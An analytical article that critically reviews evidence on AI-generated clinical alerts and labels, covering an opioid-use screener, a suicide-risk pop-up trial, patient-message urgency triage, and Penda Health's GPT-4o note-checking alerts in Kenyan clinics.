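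The dismissals are better evidence of the alert's burden on clinicians. The hospital showed about 127 alerts for each consult that came through them. If closing an alert takes five seconds, clinicians spent six hours in total closing them over eight months, which is trivial for a large hospital. Alert fatigue could be a larger burden, but the preprint doesn't report whether responses declined over time.

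The hospital could learn more from the same logs by counting only the first alert each clinician saw for each patient and checking whether anyone ordered a consult within a day, by any route. A physician could also review a sample of flagged stays that ended without a consult to estimate how many of those patients needed one.

### Did more patients see an addiction specialist?

Before the alert, clinicians at the Wisconsin hospital ordered opioid-related consults on their own judgment, and the hospital screened formally for alcohol but not for opioids. Afshar and colleagues compared March to October 2023 with the same months of 2021 and 2022, a total of 51,760 hospitalizations. Patients received a consult in 1.35% of stays before the alert and 1.51% after. Adjusted for patient characteristics, the odds ratio was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.28), so the increase could easily be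 due to chance.

The study's main test was for non-inferiority, meaning that consults had not fallen by more than half a percentage point. That margin is small compared with the 3% starting rate the team had expected when it planned the study, but it is more than a third of the actual starting rate.

The test was also easy to pass because clinicians could still order consults on their own in 2023. Even if nobody had read the alerts, the result would probably have been non-inferior. UW School of Medicine and Public Health describes the screener as "just as effective" as a provider-only approach, but the study never tested the screener without providers' own referrals.

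Afshar and colleagues' original plan, from 2023, was better. They intended to run the network on old records to find patients it would have flagged, then compare the share of those patients who saw the addiction team with the share among patients flagged after launch. The preprint instead reports consults among all inpatients. The supplement to *Clinical implementation of AI-based screening for risk for opioid use disorder*, the version published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, contains a protocol with both definitions of the main outcome. Its reporting checklist marks the item on changed outcomes as not applicable.

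At the earlier rate, the hospital would have had about 237 consults in the 2023 period. It had 267, or 30 more, which is close to the 34 that clinicians ordered through the alert. The simplest reading is that the alert added a few dozen consults and had little effect on the number ordered without it.

Although consults increased, the share of all inpatients who received a medication for opioid use disorder did not. It went from 0.76% to 0.71%, a difference that could be due to chance. About 130 patients received a medication in each of the earlier eight-month periods, and 125 did in 2023. Counseling and referral may have helped some of the patients who didn't receive medication.

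The median time to a consult order also rose, from 8.4 hours before the alert was introduced to 11.7 hours afterward, although the first redesign had aimed to speed up the process. The alert may have flagged patients whom clinicians would otherwise have missed, and those consults came later. A less welcome possibility is that some clinicians waited for the alert before thinking about opioids.

### The claim of 47% lower odds of readmission

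The readmission result compares patients who had a consult in 2023 with patients who had one in the two earlier periods.

| | 2021 and 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Stays with a consult | 460 | 267 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 63 (13.7%) | 21 (7.9%) |
| No medication for opioid use disorder | 200 (43.5%) | 142 (53.2%) |
| Alcohol misuse | 147 (32.0%) | 60 (22.5%) |
| Liver disease | 49 (10.7%) | 14 (5.2%) |

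(The preprint's text gives 385 consults in total. Its own table gives 727, as does the university's account of the published version.)

The "47% lower odds" of readmission comes from an odds ratio of 0.53 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.91), adjusted for age, sex, race and ethnicity, insurance and a general illness score. The supplement to the *Nature Medicine* version has the same figures.

The 2023 group in this comparison contains everyone who had a consult, and clinicians ordered 233 of the 267 consults without using the alert. The screener flagged only 157 stays, so at least 110 of the consults took place in stays with no alert. The university's account nevertheless describes the group as patients whom the AI identified, and contrasts them with patients whose providers initiated the consult. The American Hospital Association's *Study finds AI screening for OUD led to fewer hospital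 readmissions* calls the group "patients screened by AI".

If the old readmission rate had continued, about 37 of the 267 patients would have been readmitted within 30 days, 16 more than actually were. At that rate, about five of the 34 patients whose consults came through the alert would have been readmitted. So even if none of those 34 were, the alert's consults would account for only about five of the 16.

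Afshar and colleagues suggest that the persistent alerts had a broader effect by reminding clinicians of the patient's opioid problem and of the addiction service, which offers counseling and other help that the primary team usually doesn't. A clinician could have closed the alert and ordered the consult later, or taken more care over the discharge. This is possible, but the effect would have to be very large. If all 157 flagged patients had received a consult, about 22 readmissions would have been expected at the old rate, and the reminders would need to have prevented 16 of them. Consults outside the alert also didn't increase, though one might expect them to if clinicians were acting on reminders.

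A change in the patients is at least as plausible an explanation for the drop in readmissions. Those who had consults in 2023 were less likely to have liver disease or misuse alcohol, and fewer of them received medication, so their opioid problems may have been milder. The analysis adjusted for a general illness score but not for the severity of opioid use. The 30 additional consults can't explain the whole drop, because even if none of those patients had been readmitted, the rate would only have fallen from 13.7% to about 12%. A change in the patients could explain the rest only if it extended beyond those 30 patients. Two of the three periods also fell during the pandemic, and with only 21 readmissions in 2023, chance may have contributed.

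Readmissions among all inpatients stayed at about 14%, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.00. This is weak evidence against the screener, because 16 fewer readmissions among 17,600 stays would lower the overall rate by less than 0.1 percentage points. The planned comparison of flagged patients would have been far more informative, because it would have included those who never got a consult.

The university's account also reports savings of $108,800, which looks like a mistake. Afshar and colleagues put the screener's running costs at $106,100 for the eight months, or $6,801 per readmission avoided. Sixteen times $6,801 is about $108,800, so the "savings" appear to be the cost of avoiding the readmissions. Afshar and colleagues put the cost of an average readmission at $16,300. If the alert caused the drop, 16 fewer readmissions would save about $261,000, before subtracting the running costs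 and the $355,700 the hospital had spent on building and launching the screener.

### A pop-up compared with an icon

The Wisconsin study can't show whether a less intrusive alert would have worked as well. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two displays in a randomized trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center's neurology clinics, which didn't routinely screen every patient for suicide risk.

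The Vanderbilt model estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide within 30 days. *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning* describes it as a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. The model uses diagnosis codes, medications, past visits, demographics and the deprivation of the patient's neighborhood, but not notes. The finding about display probably also applies to text labels, because a clinician has to notice a flag before its origin can affect how they respond.

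The model put the risk at 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits, and the EHR randomly assigned each of those 596 to one of two displays. In one group, the clinician saw an interruptive pop-up and an icon in the patient summary panel. In the other, the panel showed "elevated suicide risk score", and the same pop-up opened only if the clinician hovered over it.

| | Pop-up and icon (289 visits) | Icon only (307 visits) |
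|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up made a very large difference, although the 42% overstates it. In 58 of the 121 visits where clinicians chose to assess the patient, they documented no assessment. Some may have assessed the patient without recording it, while others may have clicked that option only to close the window. Documented assessments are the safer measure, and their rate was still 22% with the pop-up, compared with 4% without it.

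A year earlier, with no flag, clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits with similar predicted risk. It seems unlikely that the icon made them less likely to ask. The trial's figures appear to count only assessments that followed a response to the flag, so they may miss clinicians who asked without responding to it. The same clinician could also get a pop-up for one patient and only an icon for the next, so some may have taken a missing pop-up as reassurance.

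The trial is less informative about whether the assessments helped anyone. Walsh and colleagues found no documented suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days in either group. The model's average predicted risk was a little over 3%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The assessments can't explain the gap between predicted and recorded attempts, because clinicians assessed hardly anyone in the icon group. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the model probably overestimated the risk in these clinics by a wide margin.

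The pop-up's success also depended on its rarity. The trial produced 289 pop-ups for 71 clinicians over six months, or about four each. In Wisconsin, a single flagged patient typically triggered ten, and a clinician who sees the same pop-up ten times for one patient has good reason to stop reading it. The tasks also differed. A neurologist can ask about suicidal thoughts during the visit, while an addiction consult brings in another team.

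Wisconsin could try showing the pop-up once a day to the patient's primary team and showing everyone else only an icon in the chart. That would spare the other teams most of the interruptions without relying on the icon alone. Another approach is to interrupt only for the most serious labels, as the red, yellow and green alerts in Kenyan clinics do.

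## Urgency and topic labels on patient messages

Clinicians eventually read nearly every patient message, so a label doesn't have to interrupt anyone, but it can change how long a message waits. If the inbox is sorted by urgency, a nurse reads a message about a numb arm before a request for a parking form.

Patients sent an average of 0.99 portal messages a year in 2020 and 2.50 in 2025, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. An urgency label doesn't need to be very good to improve on the order in which clinicians now handle these messages. In *Inbox message prioritization and management approaches in primary care*, clinicians reported dealing with quick messages first and putting off those that took more thought, so a patient with a puzzling new symptom may wait longer. The greeting also seems to matter. At Mass General Brigham, clinicians replied to 38.7% of messages that opened with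 their last name and 25.7% of those with no greeting, Medical Economics reports.

### Seventeen hours faster in Southern California

The largest reported effect comes from the Southern California Permanente Medical Group, whose doctors treat Kaiser Permanente members. In March 2023, the group introduced the Smart Messaging Tool, which sorts portal messages by topic and moves those with alarming symptoms to the top. Until then, the portal relied on patients to say how urgent their messages were. Khang Nguyen, one of the physicians behind the tool, gives the example of a patient who writes that he can't move his arm but may not know how little time he has to reach an emergency room (The Permanente Federation's *How an AI-powered messaging tool puts patient safety to the top*).

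The group published its results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025, comparing the tool's first two years with the old system across more than 3 million messages from over a million patients. The tool categorized 81% of messages correctly, against 44% for the old system, and the wait for high-acuity messages fell from 22 hours to 5. The Permanente Federation's *Modern Healthcare Names Southern California Permanente Medical Group’s Khang Nguyen, MD* (2026) defines this wait as the time until a clinician first reviewed the message, although TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster* calls the change a faster response. Patients may have waited longer for an answer.

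The tool probably doesn't account for all of the improvement. The group also set up a Centralized Messaging Hub, whose clinicians handle many kinds of portal message, and TechTarget describes the combination as instrumental. Sorting messages doesn't help while nobody is reading them. If a patient writes at 6 p.m. on Friday and the clinic opens the inbox at 8 a.m. on Monday, the message waits 62 hours wherever it is in the queue. Before NYU Langone Health introduced a similar system, messages sent outside business hours often sat unread until the next working day, according to *Developing Artificial Intelligence to Help Prioritise Patient Portal Messages*. A typical wait of five hours would be hard to reach unless someone read messages in the evenings, even if a model sorted them.

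The 81% covers all the categories, so we can't tell from it how many urgent messages the tool found. Its developers chose to accept more false positives for high-acuity labels, because missing a case of breathlessness is much worse than reading a message about a cough too early. They say this lowered the tool's scores on the usual measures.

Neither TechTarget nor The Permanente Federation gives any figure for urgent messages the tool failed to flag. If "high-acuity" refers to the tool's own label, the five-hour figure excludes urgent messages the tool missed.

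### What happens to an urgent message without a flag

Moving one message up the queue moves others down, so an urgent message that the model misses will wait longer than it would in an unsorted inbox.

A clinic receives 100 messages a day, 5 of them urgent, and its nurses answer 100 a day. They are 200 messages behind, so if they work in order of arrival, every message waits two days. Then the clinic installs a model that flags 20 messages a day, including 4 of the 5 urgent ones, and the nurses answer flagged messages the same day. That leaves time for 80 others a day. The backlog soon consists entirely of unflagged messages, and each waits 2.5 days (200/80).

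| Waiting time | Order of arrival | 20 flags a day | 70 flags a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged message | – | Same day | Same day |
| Unflagged message | 2 days | 2.5 days | 6.7 days |
| Average of all messages | 2 days | 2 days | 2 days |

With 20 flags a day, four of the five urgent patients get an answer two days sooner, and the fifth waits half a day longer. If we count a same-day answer as zero days, the average wait for an urgent message falls from two days to half a day. Most clinics would accept that. But a clinic that timed only its flagged messages would record a drop from two days to zero, because it would leave out the fifth patient.

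(Five urgent messages in 100 is a realistic number. *Examining the Complexity of Patient-Outpatient Care Team Secure Message Communication* found an urgent medical matter in 3 of 70 message threads from the US veterans' health system, which tells patients not to use messages for urgent problems.)

The last column shows the harm from flagging too many messages. A false flag adds almost no work for the nurse, who would have read the message anyway, unlike a false alarm on a radiology report. The harm is to patients whose messages aren't flagged, because they wait longer. A lower threshold for flagging will miss fewer urgent messages, but each one it misses will wait longer.

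A clinic can move any message up the queue once it has waited too long. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking*, suggest this for low-urgency messages that would otherwise stay at the bottom, and note that some health systems require a response within 72 hours. The same rule would limit the harm when a model mistakes an urgent message for a routine one.

### Topic labels at Duke and Kaiser

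The bottom row of the table doesn't change because sorting doesn't help the nurses work any faster. At Duke's endocrinology clinics, however, average turnaround fell from about three days to about one after an LLM began predicting each message's category, according to DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute. Triage nurses there receive hundreds of portal messages a week, many about appointments, forms or insurance approvals. They see the label before they open a message, so they can sort the inbox by category, handle similar requests in a batch and look for anything that needs a phone call.

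If the label is responsible, it must have done more than put urgent messages first. Batching may have saved the nurses time. They may also have started with the quick categories, which would lower the average while difficult messages waited as long as before, or longer. The figures are the team's own observations, without a comparison group, and in February 2026 the team was still working on a formal evaluation. Turnaround times for each category, particularly urgent messages, would be useful.

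Kaiser Permanente's Northern California region had earlier used labels to take messages out of the physicians' queue. *Content of Patient Electronic Messages to Physicians in a Large Integrated System* (Liu, Kaercher and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that began in 2019 and added automatic labels to the EHR in May 2022. Nurses annotated more than 20,000 messages to train the software, which predates the use of LLMs for this job. The program added a label only when it had a team ready to handle that kind of message.

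Between April and August 2023, the software gave at least one label to 77.6% of 4.7 million messages, and labelled 7.6% "emergent". Regional staff, including medical assistants, pharmacists and some physicians, resolved 31.9% of the messages they evaluated before these reached the patient's own doctor. In the invented clinic, taking 32 messages a day off the nurses would clear the backlog in just over six days, after which nobody would have to wait, whether or not their message was flagged. Other staff, including some physicians, would still have to answer those 32 messages. Liu and colleagues argue that labels can speed up the assessment of emergencies, but they measured the number of messages, not the waiting time.

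### Tests of accuracy alone

Most research on message triage measures only whether the model's label matches a clinician's. Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model-based triage of Hematology/Oncology patient messages*, built an LLM classifier for messages from patients with blood cancers at one Southern California Permanente center. Its label fills the "Topic" column in the clinician's inbox, so clinicians could use it much as Duke's nurses use their labels. The model processed 10,683 messages from 2,287 patients, and 433 of the messages (4%) were labelled urgent, meaning a clinician should review the symptoms within 24 to 48 hours.

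The abstract reports a sensitivity of 97.62% and a specificity of 84.48%. It doesn't give the size of the test sample, but these percentages and the F1 score of 89.13% all fit a small sample of 100 messages, 42 of them urgent, in which the model found 41 of the urgent messages and wrongly flagged 9 of the other 58.

At the same specificity, the model would have wrongly flagged about 1,600 of the 10,683 messages. If the 433 urgent labels are the model's own, as the wording suggests, ordinary messages must have been much easier to classify than the ones in the sample, so we can't work out how many of the 433 were correct. The study gives no reading times, and a clinic that already reads everything within a day would gain little from a label that means "within 24 to 48 hours".

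*AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reported a much harder test. The team used 2,000 messages from patients in Virginia, Washington and Ohio on Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The messages averaged 28 words and were often colloquial. Three physicians judged whether each message contained a hazard, such as a heart problem or a danger related to drug use, and found hazards in 8.2% of them. The team tested older classifiers, a decision support system already in use, and LLMs including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, alone and in combination.

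No setup reached 80% on both sensitivity and specificity, the team's minimum for triage without a physician. The best balanced single tool managed 59% on each. Two setups did find enough of the hazards to serve as a first screen for clinicians, but only by flagging most of the messages:

| Per 1,000 messages | High-recall screen | Review based on disagreement between tools |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 729 | 878 |
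| Hazards missed | 12 | 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct (calculated) | 9.7% | 8.8% |

A message picked at random had an 8.2% chance of containing a hazard, so a flag from either setup gave the clinician very little information. In a busy inbox, flagging 73% of messages would create a queue resembling the last column of the queue example, with the 12 missed hazards per 1,000 among the messages that wait longest. Newer models may do better, but the result is a good reason to test a triage tool on a clinic's own patients before using it to reorder their messages.

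### Categories or pairs

If eight messages in an inbox are all labeled "urgent", the nurse can't tell from the label which to open first. Gatto and colleagues instead had models compare two messages at a time and choose the patient who needed attention sooner.

Their main method has the model compare messages in pairs. The model reads messages A and B and gives a probability that one should come before the other, then repeats this with the messages swapped, because the order in which it reads them can affect the result. The message with the higher probability gains one point plus its margin over the other message, and the software then sorts the inbox by total score. An inbox of 30 messages has 30 × 29 / 2 = 435 pairs, which take 870 runs of the model. This is slow, but it could run while the clinician is seeing patients. A newly arrived message would need only 30 new comparisons, since the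 earlier results can be reused.

The team scored each method on how well it put the most urgent messages at the top, with a penalty for leaving them at the bottom. A random order would score about 0, and higher is better. The table shows two models that the team trained for the task.

| Test inbox | MedGemma-27B, categories | MedGemma-27B, pairs | Qwen3-32B, categories | Qwen3-32B, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
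| Posts from a Reddit medical forum | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| Messages written by the study team | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Real portal messages | 0.66 | 0.75 | Not run | Not run |

Pairs did better in four of the five comparisons and about equally well in the other. Without the special training, the advantage was less consistent. On the real messages, Qwen3-32B scored 0.62 with categories and 0.42 with pairs. Each score comes from a single inbox of about 30 messages, so a few misplaced messages could change it a lot.

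Even an accurate ranking doesn't show how urgent each message is. The top message may be routine on a quiet day, but on a day with many emergencies, even the tenth may need an urgent response. A nurse can use an urgency category to decide whether to phone the patient. A clinic could use categories to decide which messages need an answer today and pairwise comparisons to order the messages within each category.

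### How far clinicians agree on urgency

All of these scores treat some clinician's judgment as the right answer. Gatto and colleagues had two experts judge the same 20 pairs, and the experts agreed on 17 (85%). Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, was 0.63. The best model matched the experts' choices on 73% of pairs from the same kind of message. With only 20 pairs judged by both experts, the true rate of agreement between clinicians could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%, so the model may not be worse than a second clinician.

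Clinicians agreed more when they judged one message at a time than when they compared two. The three physicians in the Medicaid study had a kappa of 0.82 on whether a message contained a hazard and 0.76 on the kind of hazard, so their disagreements are unlikely to explain why the models did so badly. Pairs are probably harder to agree on because the experts had to choose between two patients even when both were about equally ill, whereas most single messages are plainly not emergencies.

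Written rules may also help. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening* describes five epilepsy specialists who labelled 503 messages using a standard procedure and reached a kappa of at least 0.80. On the messages where all five agreed, five of the six models found every urgent one. When agreement among three was enough, GPT-5 found 98% of the urgent messages and GPT-OSS 20B only 57%. Real inboxes contain disputed messages, so a test that leaves them out will make a model look safer than it is. But if two of the five specialists also called a message routine, it is a bit harsh to count the same answer from a model as a plain mistake.

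Some disagreement may come from what clinicians know about the patient. The experts who compared pairs of messages could see each patient's diagnoses and medications. When two messages seemed equally urgent, they often used the record to decide which patient was at higher risk. Two of the trained models, both based on Qwen, did little or no better with the record than without it.

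## Red, yellow and green alerts on clinic notes in Kenya

The most detailed evidence on how clinicians respond to an LLM's labels comes from Penda Health, which runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its software, AI Consult, checks the clinician's notes during the visit and interrupts only for the most serious problems. In a 2025 study, physicians who reviewed the notes found fewer errors when clinicians had the alerts. A later randomized trial found no clear benefit for patients, but it was too small to detect a modest one.

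Most Penda patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship rather than a medical degree. They treat people of every age for almost any condition, often with no senior colleague to ask, so a second opinion could help them more than it would help a hospital specialist.

### From a finished field to a colour

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how the alerts are produced. The clinician fills in the EHR as usual. Each time they leave an important field after typing in it (the main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medications), the software sends everything written so far to GPT-4o. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes the relevant guidelines and gives examples of notes that should get each colour. GPT-4o returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

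| Colour | What the clinician sees | Example from Penda |
|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | A teenager with a sore throat, a positive strep test and a diagnosis of strep throat |
| Yellow | A bell, which the clinician can open or ignore | A baby with loose stools, and no record of how often |
| Red | A pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing | A toddler with uncomplicated gastroenteritis and a prescription for metronidazole, an antibiotic |

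The toddler's clinician removed the metronidazole. In another case, a clinician had diagnosed tonsillitis in a vomiting two-year-old whose blood test also showed anaemia. A red alert quoted the blood result and recommended looking for a cause, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis.

After an edit like this, GPT-4o checks the note again, and the red alert may turn yellow or green. The clinician can also acknowledge the pop-up without changing anything.

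### Version 1 waited for a click

Penda's earlier version, launched in February 2024, gave feedback only after the clinician clicked a button and chose which type they wanted. Korom and colleagues say clinicians used it in about 60% of visits, but Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits over eight months. The 60% figure must therefore describe later months or the clinics with the highest use.

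Obong'o's team also interviewed 42 staff to learn why clinicians did or didn't click. Some saved the tool for complex cases, and others used it occasionally to confirm a decision. Clinicians often skipped it when a case looked familiar. This is a serious weakness in an error-checking tool, because a clinician who is confident but wrong sees no reason to ask for help.

The interviews also revealed problems with the advice. GPT-4 sometimes recommended medicines that aren't sold in Kenya or tests that the clinics don't usually do, and its advice on fluids for dehydration could differ from the Kenyan protocol. Four people said it had misidentified medicines, for example by calling a local cough syrup an antibiotic. Slow connections were another common complaint. Yet 99.5% of the thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings that clinicians gave the answers were positive, so such ratings are evidently a poor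 way to find a tool's problems.

In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits in which clinicians had asked for version 1's longest type of feedback. In 62% of these visits, clinicians changed nothing in response. The panel considered the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%). Penda's own staff had earlier checked 100 answers and found none harmful. At the panel's rate they would have found about eight, so the two groups probably applied different standards.

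The final notes contained 58% of the harmful advice, while clinicians acted on only 22% of the beneficial advice. The comparison is probably unfair, because clinicians could "follow" some harmful advice by doing nothing, whereas good advice usually required them to change something. The team audited the 37 most serious cases and found that most were omissions, such as GPT-4o endorsing a mistake that was already in the note.

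Still, clinicians ignored a lot of useful advice. In 362 visits they went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance, and in 118 the advice removed or reduced a risk. If we treat each risky plan as a wrong first answer, the relative AI reliance (RAIR) is roughly 25%.

### When to run the model, and when to interrupt

Version 2, which Penda introduced in January 2025, runs automatically. Penda first tried running it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan, and changing it in front of the patient was awkward. GPT-4o now runs after the clinician fills in each field, so the clinician can change the plan before explaining it.

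This created a new problem in testing. If a red alert appeared while the clinician was typing in the next field, closing the alert counted as leaving that field, so GPT-4o checked the half-written text. It often flagged something as missing, and another red alert appeared. Penda fixed this by changing the system so that closing an alert no longer triggered a check.

Penda set the threshold for a red alert by putting examples in the prompt, whereas the opioid screener had a numerical threshold. Penda included missing vital signs as a reason for red because clinicians can't safely choose tests or make a diagnosis without them. Early prompts also produced red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda thought these alerts were reasonable, but acting on all of them would have required clinicians to change how they worked too much, so it made the prompt more lenient. According to OpenAI's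 *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), Penda also had to stop alerts about missing blood pressure in children, which its clinics don't routinely measure.

The yellow bell and green tick were added later. With only red pop-ups, the tool could not flag moderate problems without interrupting clinicians. Clinicians also couldn't tell whether GPT-4o had finished, so they waited in case an alert was coming, and the tick let them move on.

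Slow responses became a problem only after launch, when many clinicians were using the system at once. Penda rebuilt the software so that the average response took less than three seconds. It had chosen GPT-4o partly for its speed. A slower reasoning model might give better advice, but the advice would be of little use if it arrived after the patient had gone to the pharmacy.

### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

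From January 30 to April 18, 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. After some clinicians left, 57 had alerts and 49 did not. GPT-4o also labelled the notes of the 49, but nobody saw those labels, so the researchers could compare the alerts one group received with those the other would have received.

The study covered 39,849 visits, but the two groups add up to 39,579, so someone probably swapped two digits. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, reviewed the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had alerts or what the study was about. The table shows the main results, which are the share of visits with an error from March onwards, after clinicians had a month to get used to the tool. The error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report.

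| Type of error | Without alerts | With alerts | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% |

These are useful improvements, but half of the visits with alerts still contained a treatment error by the panel's standard. That standard was also rather unreliable, since two physicians reviewing the same visit agreed only weakly on whether it contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29).

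A bigger concern is that the panel saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with alerts wrote notes of about 600 characters, compared with 490 for those without. If a clinician asked about fever but didn't write down the answer, the panel would have counted it as missing. The largest improvement was in history and examination, where better record-keeping matters most. But longer notes can't easily explain why clinicians with alerts also prescribed fewer wrong medicines.

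Dealing with the alerts probably took some time. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with them and 13.0 without, and the gap was largest in visits where GPT-4o ran many times.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, employed several of its authors, selected the reviewing physicians and took part in the analysis and reporting. OpenAI says it also advised Penda on developing the tool further. The random assignment and blinded review limit how much OpenAI's involvement could have affected the results, but an independent trial is better evidence.

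Clinicians also seem to have learned from the alerts. At the start of the study, 45% of visits in the alert group had a red label the first time GPT-4o checked some part of the note. By the end, this had fallen to 35%, while the rate in shadow mode stayed between 45% and 50%. Both groups had the same prompt, so changes to it can't explain the difference. Clinicians may have become better at treating patients, or better at documenting what GPT-4o checks for, which would help patients only if it also changed their care.

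### How much a colour tells the clinician

The same physician reviews show how often each colour was right. For each part of the note, the table gives the share of visits with an error, grouped by the last colour GPT-4o gave that part. It includes visits in shadow mode.

| Part of the note | Last label red | Last label yellow | Last label green |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 33% | 23% | 15% |
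| Tests | 29% | 33% | 31% |
| Diagnosis | 46% | 35% | 21% |
| Treatment | 68% | 54% | 34% |

A red label on treatment therefore had a PPV of 68%, far higher than that of the radiology proofreaders. But more than half of all visits contained a treatment error, so a red label raised the probability of an error only moderately.

The green tick is more worrying, because physicians found a treatment error in a third of the visits where the treatment ended up green. Penda added the tick to show that GPT-4o had finished checking, but a clinician could easily read it as approval and miss an error they might have caught on their own. For tests, the colours didn't help identify errors, which were about equally common under each colour.

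### Visits "left in red"

Penda tracked the share of visits "left in red" to see whether clinicians acted on red alerts. A visit was left in red if GPT-4o's last label for at least one part of the note was red. This can happen because the clinician didn't see the alert, didn't read it, or read it and disagreed.

| | With alerts | Shadow mode |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the study | 35–40% | 35–40% |
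| After fixes and coaching | 20% | 40% |

At first, the pop-ups made almost no difference. Penda reviewed the red alerts, found that most were sound, and began persuading clinicians to use them. It appointed a respected clinician at each clinic as a "peer champion" to coach colleagues. In training sessions, clinical leaders went through real cases where a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent each clinician their left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them.

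Clinicians who wrote their notes after the visit got the alert when the patient had already collected the medicine. Penda coached them to write during the visit and wait for the label before going on to the next step.

The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from 4.3% in the first month, which could be due to chance, to 12.7% afterwards. The study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of the software fixes Penda made during the first month, when responses were slow and red alerts didn't always appear. Coaching didn't work on everyone. By the end, the best tenth of clinicians left no visits in red, but the rate of visits left in red had started to rise again among the worst tenth.

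Penda's reviewers thought that following GPT-4o's red alerts might have prevented two deaths, though they knew how the cases had ended when they judged them. An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month, after GPT-4o had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the child's breathing. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. In the shadow-mode group, a young adult with chest pain died after GPT-4o had labelled the notes red, but the clinician could not see the label.

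A left-in-red rate of zero isn't ideal, because a clinician can only reach it by clearing every red alert, including those GPT-4o gets wrong. One clinician complained of getting red alerts for prescribing injections even after noting that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. Clinicians can also clear some alerts by adding a sentence to the note without changing the care. The rate measures compliance with the alerts, and Penda would need to check a sample of them to know whether clinicians were right to comply.

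The fall to 20% is more impressive given how many pop-ups clinicians saw. In the Vanderbilt suicide-risk trial, clinicians got about four pop-ups each in six months. The median Penda clinician with alerts had 395 visits in the study's 11 weeks, and if about 40% of those began with a red label, the clinician saw pop-ups in nearly 160 visits. Clinicians may tolerate frequent interruptions if the advice concerns the patient in front of them and they can act on it at once, and it probably also helps if someone checks whether they do.

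### A randomized trial with no clear benefit for patients

The 2025 study also asked patients how they felt eight days later, but most didn't answer. Among those who did, 3.8% felt no better when clinicians had the alerts, compared with 4.3% when they didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A trial designed mainly to measure patient outcomes began four days after the study ended.

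Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at Penda's 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Researchers phoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinician had alerts.

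Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with alerts (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of the alerts (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The true effect could therefore range from 45% lower odds of failure with alerts to 8% higher odds.

The Gates Foundation funded the trial. Agweyu and colleagues report that OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the trial's design or analysis, and that two authors hold stock options in Penda.

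The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was very optimistic. If failures fell by 13%, as treatment errors had in the earlier study, there would be about three fewer per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's authors, told NPR (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 patients. The trial makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it provides little evidence on whether there is a small one.

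The results for notes and plans were much clearer. In a sample of 2,000 visits, clinicians with alerts had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis, their treatment plan and the completeness of their notes. But the researchers found little change in particular decisions. Clinicians with alerts prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a high fever, compared with 79% for clinicians without them. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition were also similar. These groups of patients were small, so the trial could have missed modest improvements. Across all patients, alerts lowered antibiotic costs by $0.15 per person, while running GPT-4o cost $0.04.

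Penda didn't reward or require clinicians' use of the alerts during the trial. This makes the trial a fairer test of what a clinic would get by just switching the software on. It may also have reduced the benefit, since the pop-ups had achieved little before Penda began its coaching campaign. A trial comparing alerts alone with alerts plus coaching would show how much the coaching adds.

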